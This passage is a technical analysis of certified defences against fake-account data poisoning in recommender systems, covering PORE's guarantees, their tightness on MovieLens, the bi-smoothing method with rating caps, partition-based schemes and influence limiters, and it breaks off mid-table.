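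A finished list can't reflect the user's latest clicks, however. To produce a new list by vote, the platform would have to run every base recommender whose sample includes that user, which is about 8,300 models per request at the MovieLens-1M setting. PORE therefore suits recommendations computed in advance, such as a weekly email, better than a feed that changes with every swipe.

Large numbers of users and items also mean more bounds, each with a smaller share of the permitted error, but this is one of the lesser problems. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes tests of a new recommender in two feeds of the short-video app Kuaishou that have 400 million daily users. KuaiRand, a public data set that *ROCS* (2026) uses for its experiments, has 4,369,953 items. A platform with that many users and items would need about $1.7\times10^{15}$ bounds, a billion times as many as MovieLens-100k.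 Yet the margins would be only about 45% wider for the same number of votes, and roughly doubling the number of base recommenders would make up for this. The platform also would not have to calculate each bound separately, because the vast majority of items get no votes from a given user's base recommenders and all have the same upper bound.

A platform of this size could also accept weaker certificates. With lists of ten, N′ = 1 and samples that contain about 1% of the users, 10,000 base recommenders would give each user around 100 votes and take about as much computing as 100 full trainings. Under the tighter limit on the rivals' total, a film or video that gets about half of those votes can be guaranteed against one fake user. Only users with such a clear favourite would have any guarantee, and it would cover only that item.

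## How tight the certificate is

PORE's guarantee is close to the largest that anyone could prove from the same votes. Even the largest provable guarantee can be far below what happens in a real attack. For PORE, that gap is probably large, but nobody has measured it.

### The worst base algorithm

Jia, Cao and Gong showed that no larger guarantee for bagging classifiers could hold for every base algorithm if the certificate uses only the vote shares. For an attacker with one more poisoned example than the certificate allows, they constructed a base algorithm that produces exactly the known vote shares on clean data but votes for the runner-up whenever a sample contains a poisoned example. The runner-up then ties with the winning label or beats it.

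The theorem requires the lower bound on the winner's vote share and the upper bound on the runner-up's to add up to at most 1. The other labels must also be able to take up the remaining votes without any exceeding the runner-up's bound. If either condition fails, simple addition gives tighter bounds.

Jia and colleagues state no such theorem for lists, but the vote count behind their proof leads to one. In the earlier hypothetical example, the user's four wanted films had 60, 40, 20 and 10 votes per 1,000 samples, one fake user added 57 votes, and the certificate guaranteed three films. The seven strongest rivals had 20, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 votes. If the base algorithm gave 16 of the new votes to the weakest four rivals, each of them could reach 11. The film with 10 votes would then drop out, leaving exactly three wanted films, so the certificate equals the true worst case.

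The same construction works in general. The attacker does best by spreading the new votes so that the weakest rival that has to catch up rises as high as possible, and that level is exactly the limit in Theorem 1. This also holds for N′ above 1, because a base recommender with a fake user in its sample can recommend N′ different rivals. Apart from rounding and ties, improving on Theorem 1 therefore requires more information than the exact item probabilities, either about the fake users or about the base algorithm.

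### Upper limits on the guarantee

Since the base algorithm enters Theorem 1 only through the item probabilities, the most favourable probabilities show the best result that any base algorithm could achieve. Let *g* be the factor by which *e* fake users multiply the number of possible samples that contain user *u*:

$$g=\frac{n}{n+1-s}\cdot\frac{n+1}{n+2-s}\cdots\frac{n+e-1}{n+e-s}.$$

The gain σ is then (*g* − 1)*s*/*n*. With N′ = 1, the probabilities of all items for this user add up to *s*/*n*. The best case for a guarantee of *r* films is that *r* wanted films share this total equally and no rival gets any votes. Each wanted film then has *s*/(*nr*), and the attacker can lift each of N − *r* + 1 rivals to σ/(N − *r* + 1). The films are safe if

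$$r<\frac{N+1}{g}.$$

The table shows the largest possible *r* for lists of ten. For each data set, the larger sample size is the one Jia and colleagues used when measuring accuracy without an attack.

| Data set and sample size | 1 fake user | 3 fake users | 5 fake users | 10 fake users | Most fake users with any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100k, *s* = 200 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
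| MovieLens-100k, *s* = 300 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| MovieLens-1M, *s* = 500 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 27 |
| MovieLens-1M, *s* = 1,000 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 13 |

With the default settings on MovieLens-100k, the certificate can cover at most eight films per user, even against a single fake user, and it guarantees nothing against eleven or more. Real users get much weaker guarantees than these limits allow. Guaranteeing even one film against ten fake users would require about 96% of a user's base recommenders to recommend it. In the worked example, the invented user's favourite film got 31% of the votes, and the user had no guarantee against six or more fake users.

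Classifiers have a related limit. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that bagging guarantees nothing once the attacker can influence more than half of the base classifiers. On MovieLens-100k with samples of 200 users, three fake users are enough for at least one of them to appear in 51% of the samples that contain a given user. PORE's guarantee can still hold past that point because the attacker needs ten new votes for every old one to push a user's favourite film out of a list of ten.

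For samples that are small compared with the platform, the most fake users that any guarantee can withstand is roughly

$$\frac{n}{s}\,\ln(N+1).$$

On MovieLens-100k, the exact limit depends far more on the sample size than on the list length. Halving the sample size to 100 users raises the limit from 10 to 21 fake users, while doubling the list to 20 films raises it only to 12.

### Keeping the whole list

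To guarantee all ten recommendations, the platform has to keep every other film out of the list. The attacker can give all the new votes to one film instead of splitting them among several, so the weakest film in the list must lead the strongest film outside it by more than σ.

With N′ = 1, ten films on MovieLens-100k have to share a total probability of 0.212, so the weakest has at most 0.021, less than the 0.057 that one fake user can add. A larger N′ helps because each base recommender can then vote for several films in the list. If every base recommender names only films from the same ten and spreads its votes evenly among them, N′ = 3 is enough against one fake user and N′ = 7 against two. No N′ is enough against three fake users, because they can add 0.219 and each film can have at most 0.212.

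The drawback of a larger N′ is that the weaker guarantees hold against fewer fake users. With N′ = 5, a single film can be safe against at most four fake users, compared with ten when N′ = 1. A platform that wanted to protect both entire lists and individual favourites would have to compute certificates for two values of N′.

To protect a whole list on MovieLens-100k against ten fake users, *g* must stay below 2, which limits each sample to 64 users. Those users would supply about three training ratings per film. The base recommenders would have to learn each person's ten favourites from so little data and agree on them almost every time, which seems very unlikely.

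The limits are looser on MovieLens-1M. With samples of 500 and N′ = 10, a whole list could be safe against up to eight fake users. With N′ = 1, the limit in the table is ten certified films against one fake user, but 100,000 base recommenders would be too few to prove it. Each film would get about 828 votes, giving a lower bound of roughly 0.0066, which is less than σ alone (0.0075).

### Keeping a promoted item out

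Although Jia and colleagues left promotion attacks to future work, their vote count already shows when a promoted item *t* can't get into a user's list. This is certain if at least N other items each satisfy

$$\underline{p}_i>\overline{p}_t+\sigma .$$

At least N items then stay ahead of the promoted one, so it cannot enter the list. If the exact probabilities fail this test, there is some base algorithm for which the attacker could promote the item into the list or at least tie it for the last place.

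A platform can count the users who fail the test to get an upper bound on how many people could see the promoted item. Under the default settings on MovieLens-100k, this bound is worthless because it includes all 943 users. The tenth-strongest film can have at most 21 votes per 1,000 samples, and one fake user can give the promoted item 57. Every user therefore fails the test, even if no base recommender has ever recommended the item.

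The remedies are the same as for whole lists, but the test is easier to pass for an obscure item than for one that was just outside the list. Shorter lists also help. In a list of three, the films could have up to 71 votes each, enough to stop one fake account from getting an unknown product onto the list. *IndirectAD* reported results with a budget of three fake accounts. On MovieLens-1M with samples of 500, a list of ten could in principle exclude an item promoted by that many accounts if N′ is at least 3. The ten films would have to share practically all the votes. For N′ = 3, each could then have 24.8 votes per 1,000 samples, just above the 24.4 that the attacker can add.

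### Where the proof gives ground

The certificate probably loses the most tightness because its proof uses nothing about how the base algorithm works. If one fake user is in a sample of 200, the proof assumes the attacker can choose the recommendations for all 199 others. No reasonable algorithm would give one fake user that much control over everyone at once. Jia and colleagues suggest using knowledge of a particular base algorithm to prove stronger guarantees.

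Even a weak guarantee about how samples containing a fake user vote could make the certificate much stronger. Take a user whose clean samples all vote for the same film, with N′ = 1 and a list of ten. Suppose someone proved that at least one in eleven of the samples containing a fake user would also vote for it. Ten rivals would have to overtake the film to push it off the list, but the remaining votes from those samples could at best give all ten as many votes as the film gets from them. The clean samples would then keep the film ahead, so it would be safe against any number of fake users for which the guarantee holds, instead of ten at most. For item-based recommendation, such a proof would have to bound how far one extra row can change the similarities between films. Nobody seems to have published one.

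The proof also allows for fake users who rate every item. On MovieLens-100k, one such account would supply about a tenth of the ratings in a sample of 200 users. Capping the number of ratings per account makes the certificate somewhat tighter.

Sampling error matters less with 100,000 base recommenders, except close to the limits. For a film that every base recommender recommends, the lower bound on MovieLens-100k is about 0.204, and the limit for ten fake users is 0.203. With fewer base recommenders, the platform couldn't certify even this ideal case. Replacing N′ with N′*s*/*n* in the cap on the rivals' combined probability also mainly helps small ensembles. In the worked example with 100,000 base recommenders, the tighter cap would change nothing, because it would be 0.112 and the ten rivals' upper bounds sum to only 0.082.

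Certifying each user separately adds a subtler kind of slack. Averaging the certified values amounts to letting the attacker use a different set of fake ratings against each genuine user, when one set has to work against everyone. Chen and colleagues studied this problem for classifiers. They compute the largest number of predictions that a single attack on the training data can change, and show that counting individually certified predictions often greatly underestimates how many withstand the attack. The exact calculation is NP-hard, so they split the test set into small groups, solve each group separately and add up the results. Larger groups give tighter bounds but take longer.

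For PORE, this approach wouldn't help by itself. In Chen and colleagues' setting, an attacker who alters certain training examples affects only some base classifiers, and different predictions depend on different classifiers. In PORE's ideal ensemble, however, an added fake user shares samples equally often with every genuine user. PORE allows any base algorithm, including one that makes the worst recommendation to every user in those samples at once. Joint certification would help only if combined with some knowledge of the base algorithm, which might show that ratings that worsen recommendations for one group of users don't affect another group.

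### The budgets of real attacks

Most of the attacks described earlier used fake accounts equal to about 1% of the genuine users. On MovieLens-100k this is nine accounts, just inside the limit of ten, where at most one film can have a guarantee. On MovieLens-1M it is about sixty, more than twice the limit of 27. To guarantee anything against sixty accounts, a platform would need samples of fewer than about 240 users, and even then the guarantee would cover only users whose base recommenders nearly all agree. Betello's experiments used fake users equal to as much as 20% of the data set, far more than the certificate can cover.

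The certificate is most pessimistic in assuming that the attacker controls every vote from a sample that contains a fake user. With sixty fake users and samples of 500, that would be about 99.4% of the samples. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, about as many fake accounts increased the share of people who saw a promoted film by only about half. The comparison is rough, because they attacked a single model and wanted to promote films, not ruin recommendation lists, but it suggests that fake accounts control far less than the proof assumes.

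How far the certified accuracy falls below the true worst-case accuracy is an open question. Jia and colleagues report the ensemble's certified accuracy and its accuracy without an attack, but not its accuracy under any attack. Testing the ensemble against the best known attacks would give an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, and the certificate already gives a lower bound. If the two bounds were close, the platform would know its real exposure. If they were far apart, the experiment couldn't show whether the proof or the attacks were too weak.

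### The lethal dose

All these limits concern voting over random samples, and a different kind of defence might do better. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that if the most data-efficient learner needs at least *n* clean examples to make an accurate prediction, then no possible defence with a training set of *N* examples can tolerate more than *N*/*n* poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. (*N* and *n* keep these meanings throughout this subsection.) They assume an attacker who knows the distribution of the clean data and can add and remove examples.

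The reasoning compares two possible worlds with different correct predictions. If the worlds differ in only 1% of their data, a learner needs on the order of a hundred examples before it is likely to see any difference. An attacker who changes 1% of the training set can make one world look exactly like the other, so no learner can know which prediction is right. A task that takes more examples to learn is therefore easier to poison.

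Wang and colleagues prove the rule for some simple tasks. In one, the learner already knows which inputs belong together and only has to match *k* groups with *k* labels. It needs on the order of *k* examples, and an attacker has to poison about 1/*k* of the data. In another, the learner has to memorise each of *m* unrelated inputs, and the same relation holds with *m* in place of *k*.

The conjecture also implies that voting is close to the best defence. If a platform divides *N* examples into *N*/*n* groups and trains one classifier on each, each added example can change only one vote. With a clear majority, the prediction can withstand a number of poisoned examples proportional to *N*/*n*, which matches the conjectured limit. PORE's limit has the same form. For a list of ten, it is about 2.4 times the number of users divided by the sample size. If a recommender needs a sample that large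 to learn from, the conjecture implies that PORE's limit can be improved only by a constant factor. Applying the conjecture to recommendation is an extrapolation, though, because Wang and colleagues consider single labels, not lists.

Noisy data, such as people's ratings, may also tolerate more corruption than the conjecture suggests. If a coin lands on heads 51% of the time, a learner needs about 2,500 tosses to identify the more likely side 84% of the time, so the lethal dose for a million tosses should be around 400. But heads would lead by about 20,000 in those million tosses, and an attacker would have to flip about 10,000 results to cancel this lead. The ratio between the actual and predicted doses grows as the coin gets closer to fair, so the rule can't hold for every task with the same constant.

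*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) also objects that the conjecture considers each test example separately, when the poison that breaks one prediction may not break another. The conjecture may therefore overestimate how much an attacker can lower overall accuracy with a single set of poisoned data.

Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, proved a limit on the best possible defence when the attacker wants one particular wrong prediction. They considered tasks in which some rule in a known class labels everything correctly. If the attacker can change a share η of the training data, the lowest error that any learner can guarantee is proportional to *d*η, where *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. More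 flexible classes are therefore more vulnerable, much as the conjecture predicts.

Attacks do more damage if no rule is perfect. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the unavoidable extra error is then about $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. With *d* = 10 and 0.1% of the data poisoned, $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is 0.1. The paper's opening example is a business that uses fake likes and comments to push its content to chosen users.

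The proof of this lower limit also starts with a coin. A learner sees many tosses and has to predict one more, while an attacker who knows the outcome of that toss can alter a share η of the others. A good learner has to switch its prediction from tails to heads as the coin's probability of heads rises past one half, and the switch has to happen within about $\sqrt{\eta}$ of one half. For some coin in this range, the attacker can change the prediction with a probability of about $\sqrt{\eta}$ by shifting the apparent probability of heads by η. For a recommender, the counterpart would be two films that a user likes almost equally. No defence can be expected to pick the preferred film reliably when an attacker can alter the data.

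Only randomised learners can reach the limit of Chornomaz and colleagues, since an attacker can drive the error of any deterministic learner close to 1 with very little poisoned data. They also show how to convert a randomised learner so that it keeps its guarantee even if the attacker sees its random choices in advance. But the conversion produces a different learner, so PORE still has to draw its samples after the ratings arrive.

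If the conjecture is roughly right, a stronger certificate requires a base recommender that can learn from fewer users. Wang and colleagues tested the equivalent for image classifiers by training them on altered copies of the images as well as the originals. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the base classifiers needed half as much data for the same accuracy, so the researchers could divide the data into twice as many groups. The number of poisoned images that the vote could tolerate roughly doubled. On a collection of traffic signs, that number more than tripled.

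Jia, Cao and Gong had similar success on CIFAR-10 when their base classifiers started from a model trained on other photographs, assuming that nobody had poisoned that model. A recommender might similarly start from descriptions of the films, provided that the platform writes them and no user's ratings influence them. If base recommenders could then learn as much from 100 users as they now do from 200, the limit on MovieLens-100k would rise from 10 fake users to 21 without changing the proof.

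## Certificates when each fake user can give only a few ratings

PORE's proof allows a fake user to rate every film, but Lai and colleagues point out that many attacks on graphs give a fake node no more links than an average genuine one. Their method, node-aware bi-smoothing, limits the number of links per fake node in its proof. They designed it mainly for labelling the nodes of a graph and then adapted it to recommendation, where it treats the rating matrix as a graph with users and items as nodes and ratings as links.

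### Deleting users and ratings

Each base recommender trains on a randomly thinned copy of the rating matrix. To make the copy, the platform deletes each user, with all their ratings, with probability $p_n$, then deletes each remaining rating with probability $p_e$. It collects N′ votes from the trained recommender for every user who still has a rating. The N items with the most votes form each user's list, as in PORE.

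The attacker can add at most *e* fake users with at most *b* ratings each (Lai and colleagues write ρ and τ for these limits). A fake user loses all influence on a base recommender if the platform deletes the account, which has probability $p_n$. If the account survives, its *b* ratings may still all disappear one by one, with probability $p_e^b$. The deletions are independent, so the chance that no fake rating is left from any of the *e* accounts is

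$$\hat p=\bigl(p_n+(1-p_n)\,p_e^{\,b}\bigr)^e .$$

The formula assumes that the base algorithm ignores users without ratings. It also covers fake users with fewer than *b* ratings, because they are more likely to be left with none.

In their node-labelling tests, Lai and colleagues got good certificates with $p_n$ = 0.9 and $p_e$ of 0.8 or 0.1, depending on the variant. The table gives $\hat p$ for these values.

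| $p_e$ | Ratings per fake user | 1 fake user | 3 fake users | 5 fake users | 10 fake users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.933 | 0.812 | 0.706 | 0.499 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 0.911 | 0.755 | 0.627 | 0.393 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.349 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.349 |

The last two rows show what deleting users achieves by itself. At $p_e$ = 0.8, the chance that an account's 100 ratings are all deleted individually is about 2 in 10 billion, so a cap of 100 has practically no effect. At $p_e$ = 0.1, even a cap of five has practically no effect. At $p_e$ = 0.8, ten accounts with five ratings each are about as dangerous as 6.6 accounts without a cap, and ten accounts with ten ratings each are about as dangerous as 8.9.

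### The theorem beside PORE's

A sample from the poisoned matrix that has lost every fake rating follows the same distribution as a sample from the clean matrix. A wanted item with probability $p_i$ therefore keeps at least $\hat p\,p_i$. In the other samples, the proof lets the attacker choose all N′ votes for user *u*, provided that *u* is still there. The chance that *u* has no ratings left is

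$$p_0=p_n+(1-p_n)\,p_e^{\,d(u)},$$

where *d*(*u*) is the number of ratings that *u* has in the training data. For a user with 90 ratings, $p_0$ is practically equal to $p_n$.

Theorem 3 of Lai and colleagues then guarantees *r* wanted items if

$$\hat p\,\underline p_{r}\;>\;\min_{c}\ \frac{S_c+N'(1-\hat p)(1-p_0)}{c}.$$

Here $\underline p_r$ is the lower bound for the *r*-th wanted item and $S_c$ is the sum of the upper bounds for *c* of the N − *r* + 1 strongest rivals. The argument about rivals sharing the new votes comes from PORE.

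The printed condition is stricter than it has to be. Rivals also lose the votes they had in samples that now contain fake ratings, and the proof accordingly arrives at $\hat p\,S_c$, but the theorem has $S_c$. With the proof's version, dividing by $\hat p$ gives

$$\underline p_{r}\;>\;\min_{c}\ \frac{S_c+N'\sigma}{c},\qquad \sigma=(1-p_0)\left(\frac{1}{\hat p}-1\right),$$

which has the same form as PORE's shared limit. The two methods then correspond term by term.

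| | PORE | Node-aware bi-smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | exactly *s* users, with all their ratings | each user with probability $1-p_n$, each rating with probability $1-p_e$ |
| Largest possible item probability | *s*/*n* | $1-p_0$ |
| Chance that a sample containing *u* is free of fake ratings | 1/*g* | $\hat p$ |
| Votes that one item can gain, σ | (*g* − 1)*s*/*n* | $(1/\hat p-1)(1-p_0)$ |
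| Ratings allowed per fake user | any number | at most *b* |

PORE's theorem also has a separate limit for a single rival, which can gain at most σ, not N′σ. Theorem 3 lacks this limit, which makes no difference when N′ = 1 but can weaken the guarantee it gives from the same votes when N′ is above 1.

If the platform deletes no individual ratings ($p_e$ = 0), the formula no longer depends on the cap, and the method becomes PORE with slightly different sampling. With $p_n$ = 0.788, an average sample has 200 of the 943 users, and 1/$\hat p$ for one fake user is 1.269, close to PORE's *g* of 1.267 for samples of exactly 200.

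Sampling each user independently also makes the base recommenders easier to update, whether or not ratings are capped. PORE draws a fixed number of users, so every new account changes everyone else's chance of being drawn. Under bi-smoothing, a platform could update its existing base recommenders by adding each new account to each sample with probability $1-p_n$, without resampling existing users. The attacker must not be able to predict these random choices.

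An implementation also has to delete each rating separately. Lai and colleagues write that the second step "removes items", but the formula would be wrong if that step removed whole films. Suppose a fake user rates only the favourite film of user *u*, with $p_n$ = 0.9 and $p_e$ = 0.8. The formula gives a 98% chance that the fake rating is deleted. If the platform deleted whole films, most samples would lose the favourite film entirely, so it couldn't get votes from them. Only 90% of the samples that still include it would be free of the fake rating.

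The theorem for general graphs seems to have this fault. Its method can delete the nodes at both ends of a link, and its formula counts a fake link as gone if the genuine node it connects to is deleted. The samples this adds are missing nodes that the attacker chose to link to, but the proof treats them as ordinary clean samples. With $p_n$ = 0.9, $p_e$ = 0.1 and ten fake nodes with five links each, the formula gives a probability of 0.68. Without the questionable samples it would be 0.35, which is too low for a certificate, because Lai and colleagues show that a node's label can be certified only if the probability is above one half. Theorem 3 avoids this problem because fake users link only to items, and its method deletes only users and ratings.

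### What the cap is worth

Deleting ratings also leaves the recommenders less data to learn from. When 85% of MovieLens-100k is used for training, the average user has 90 ratings, and $p_e$ = 0.8 leaves 18 of them. A platform could instead protect itself by deleting a few more users and leaving everyone else's ratings intact.

The table compares these options for the invented user whose favourite film got 31% of the votes, assuming that the votes keep the same proportions. It uses the proof's version of the condition and leaves out sampling error.

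| Users deleted | Ratings deleted from the rest | Ratings left for training | Fake users withstood, 5 ratings each | Fake users withstood, any number of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | none | 8,500 | 12 | 12 |
| 90% | 80% | 1,700 | 19 | 12 |
| 93.3% | none | 5,700 | 19 | 19 |

The third option is as strong as the second against accounts with five ratings and stronger against everyone else. It also leaves more than three times as many ratings. This is no accident of the numbers. For the same protection, deleting only users always leaves

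$$\frac{1-p_e^{\,b}}{1-p_e}=1+p_e+\dots+p_e^{\,b-1}$$

times as many ratings as deleting both. The factor is 1 if each fake user has a single rating, and it grows with *b*.

Losing four ratings in five hurts item-based recommendation even more, because it learns from pairs of films that the same person rated, and only about 4% of a user's pairs survive. The 94 users in an average sample then supply about as many pairs as four users with all their ratings would, while the third option has 63 such users. However, each user appears in only 6.7% of the samples under the third option, instead of 10%, so the platform needs about 50% more base recommenders for the same number of votes.

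Some algorithms might still learn more from a few ratings by each of many users than from full histories of fewer users, and we can't tell from the formula whether they do. Lai and colleagues did find in their node-labelling tests that deleting links as well as nodes gave better certificates, once they trained enough models, but they kept $p_n$ at 0.9 and varied only $p_e$. To show that the cap is useful, they would have had to compare it with a higher $p_n$.

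### The experiment on MovieLens

Lai and colleagues compared their method with PORE on MovieLens-100k, using SAR, an item-based recommender, as the base algorithm. They trained on 85% of each user's ratings, drew 100,000 random samples, recommended ten films per user and set α = 0.01. They limited each fake user to ten ratings and certified the overlap between each real user's recommended films and test items.

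| Fake users | Certified precision, PORE | Certified precision, bi-smoothing | Certified recall, PORE | Certified recall, bi-smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.209 | 0.170 | 0.174 |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.021 |

The average number of guaranteed hits per list rises from 0.56 to 0.81 against three fake users, but only from 0.15 to 0.18 against ten, or about one more guaranteed hit for every 33 users. With ten fake users, at least 82% of users still have no guaranteed hit. These values aren't comparable with those that Jia and colleagues published, because the average user here has about 16 test items instead of 26, which lowers precision even without an attack.

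Lai and colleagues define the average certifiable radius as the sum of certified precision over all numbers of fake users. It is 0.617 for bi-smoothing and 0.427 for PORE. On average, a place in the list is guaranteed to hold a hit against about 0.6 fake users with bi-smoothing and 0.4 with PORE, counting places without any guarantee as zero.

Unlike PORE's figures, the bi-smoothing figures hold only when each fake account gives at most ten ratings, for a total of at most 100 fake ratings. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that PORE assumes a stronger attacker. A platform that does cap ratings per account can ignore this difference and use the higher figure, but the comparison is unfair to PORE as a test of which method is better.

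The cap may not be the cause of the improvement. With $p_n$ = 0.9 and $p_e$ = 0.8, three fake users with ten ratings each are equivalent to 2.7 without a cap. PORE's certified precision falls from 0.203 with no fake users to 0.056 with three. If it fell in a straight line, it would be about 0.073 at 2.7, still below 0.081. The real curve probably falls faster at first and then flattens, which would put the value at 2.7 even lower. A value of $p_e$ closer to 1 would make the cap help more, but it would also leave even less data. In the node-labelling tests, the variant that the recommender uses did best with $p_e$ at 0 or 0.1, where a cap of ten ratings has no effect on Theorem 3.

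A difference in sample size is a likelier explanation, since PORE's guarantees depend heavily on sample size. Comparing PORE using samples of 94 users with bi-smoothing at $p_n$ = 0.9 would remove that difference. A third run with $p_e$ set to 0 would show how much the cap adds.

Comparing certificates also requires checking what the permitted error α covers. In PORE, it covers the certificates of all users together. For node labels, Lai and colleagues divide α only among the possible labels of one node. Using their approach for recommendation with α = 0.01 would limit the error for each user separately, so a run over 943 users could contain about nine wrong certificates on average.

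Lai and colleagues tried a real attack only on the node-labelling version. On a graph of 2,995 scientific papers, 50 fake nodes lowered accuracy from 0.784 to 0.762, while the certificate guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.021.

### Whether a platform can enforce a cap

Ten ratings per account is a low cap. An average training user on MovieLens-100k has nine times as many, and Xie and colleagues gave each of their fake users 38 on MovieLens-1M. The certificate for *b* = 10 doesn't cover fake users with that many ratings. A certificate for *b* = 38 would, but if each rating is deleted independently with probability $p_e$ = 0.8, the chance of deleting all 38 is only about 2 in 10,000. For a cap of 100 to help as much as a cap of five does at this $p_e$, the platform would have to delete 98.9% of ratings, leaving an average user with one.

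A platform can enforce the cap by training on only ten ratings per account and ignoring the rest. If it applied this limit to everyone, though, it would keep at most 9,430 of the 85,000 training ratings. Users with many ratings would lose the most. Someone with 500 ratings would get recommendations based on 2% of them, before the random deletions start.

The theorem requires the cap only for accounts that join after the platform has fixed its clean matrix, so existing users could keep all their ratings. The cap could still frustrate a genuine new user, who might rate 50 films on the first evening and see the system ignore 40 of them. Raising the cap for older accounts would help such users, but an attacker can let accounts age, so the certificate would have to use the higher cap for any account old enough to qualify. Proof of purchase or identity would be a better reason to lift the limit,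 if the attacker can't easily fake it.

A cap also pushes attackers to register more accounts. With $p_n$ = 0.9 and $p_e$ = 0.8, 100 ratings from one account leave 90% of samples untouched, compared with 39% if the ratings are spread over ten accounts and 13% if they are spread over 100. So a cap is useful if accounts are costly to create, but in that case PORE's limit on the number of fake accounts already provides most of the protection.

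### Fixed groups instead of random samples

Lai and colleagues say computing time is the main drawback of their method and suggest replacing random samples with a fixed scheme. Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2021) already provides one for classifiers. It assigns each training example permanently to one of *k* groups, trains one classifier per group and takes a majority vote. Each added example can change only one vote, so adding *e* examples cannot change a prediction that leads the runner-up by more than 2*e* votes.

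Using groups is attractive for a recommender because it takes far less computing than random sampling. Training on ten groups of about 94 users takes about as much computing as training once on the full matrix, whereas training on 100,000 random samples of that size takes about 10,000 times as much. The vote count is exact, so the certificate needs no confidence bounds or permitted error α.

Each user's row lies in only one group, and most base recommenders can serve only the users they trained on. With these recommenders, each user gets a single list, so there is nothing to vote on. One fake account in the same group could change that list completely. The platform could still guarantee a minimum number of unaffected groups, because *e* fake users can reach at most *e* groups. With ten groups and three fake users, at least seven groups would keep their lists unchanged, but no user would know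 in advance whether they were in one of them.

Item-based recommendation can avoid this problem because it needs other people's ratings only to measure how similar films are, and can then apply these similarities to anyone's history. Each of the ten groups could therefore vote on every user's list. But an attacker can choose which groups the fake accounts join, so if three groups voted for a film, three fake accounts could remove all its votes. Even a film with all ten votes is safe against at most nine fake users. With random samples that keep 10% of users, the corresponding limit is 22, because attackers can't choose which samples their accounts will enter.

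The platform could also divide the ratings, rather than the users, into groups, so that each user has ratings in many groups. *Deep Partition Aggregation* doesn't work well in this form if an account can give many ratings. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes the same difficulty for graphs. If the method distributes links among subgraphs, one fake node with many links can affect many subgraphs, and the guarantee may become useless. Keeping all of a node's links in one subgraph prevents this, but keeping all of a user's ratings in one group would bring back the original obstacle for recommenders.

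A rating cap also limits the damage here, but not enough. Suppose a platform distributes 85,000 ratings over 20 groups. An average user has 4.5 ratings in each group, and two fake accounts with ten ratings each could place a rating in all 20. With more groups, the attacker reaches a smaller share of them, but each recommender is trained on even fewer ratings.

### Work since 2023

No further certificate for recommendation lists seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Lai's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2025), repeats Theorem 3 and the comparison with PORE, with the same figures. Her later work with colleagues turned to graphs. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) aims to make certificates for graph neural networks easier to deploy, and the 2025 method based on subgraphs covers labelling nodes and whole graphs. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks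 against Graph Poisoning Attacks* criticises earlier certificates for holding only with high probability and for allowing only one type of change, such as added nodes.

A more promising idea when each fake user can give only a few ratings is to certify many users together. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) did this for node labels. On Citeseer, a network of 3,327 scientific papers, certifying nodes together guaranteed 81.2% of the labels when the attacker could add fake nodes equal to 5% of the graph, while certifying them one at a time guaranteed none. The collective calculation took less than a minute.

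Many graph neural networks combine information only from nodes a few links away, so a fake node with few links can influence only its neighbourhood. Capping a fake user's ratings may limit its influence much less in a recommender, because even a few ratings can place it close to most other users. In MovieLens-100k, an average film has 59 ratings. A fake user who rates ten such films can be two links away from as many as 590 of the 943 users, and more if the films are popular.

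Studying the base models could also lead to progress. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) certifies the individual classifiers in a partition as well as their vote, so an attacker who changes a few training labels in one group doesn't automatically control that group's vote. This result concerns class labels and an attacker who can't add data, but a similar proof for recommenders could make much better use of a rating cap than deleting ratings at random.

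## Guarantees that limit the damage without fixing the list

With its default settings on MovieLens-100k, PORE can't guarantee anything against more than ten fake users. Some theorems from the 2000s hold against far larger attacks, in one case against billions of fake votes per item. They bound quantities such as the total error in a user's predictions or the number of bad recommendations a user follows, rather than changes to the list itself. They also rely on how well earlier predictions matched the user's own verdicts, which PORE doesn't use.

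### Influence that raters have to earn

The influence limiter dates from 2007. As Resnick and Sami explain in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), it processes ratings in the order they arrive and tracks each rater's credit. When a rating changes the prediction for a target user, the system waits until that user has rated the item, then raises the rater's credit if the change made the prediction better and lowers it if the change made it worse.

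Every account starts with a credit of *c*/*e*, where *e* is the number of fake accounts the platform wants to withstand and *c* is the total damage it will tolerate. On each new item, the system shrinks an account's influence until the most damage the account could do is no more than its current credit. An account can therefore do at most *c*/*e* more damage than good, so *e* accounts together can do at most *c* in net damage.

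Suppose *c* = 1 and *e* = 100, so a new account has a credit of 0.01. Predictions run from 0 to 1, the target user's verdict is 1 (liked) or 0 (disliked), and the error is the squared difference. If the prediction is 0.5 when the account rates an item, a shift of *d* toward the verdict lowers the error by $d-d^2$, and a shift away from it raises the error by $d+d^2$. The system allows the largest shift, up to 0.5, for which $d+d^2$ is no more than the credit. The table shows what happens when an attacker rates eight items honestly and then lies twice.

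| Item | Credit before | Shift in the prediction | Rating | Credit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 | honest | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.075 | 0.070 | honest | 0.140 |
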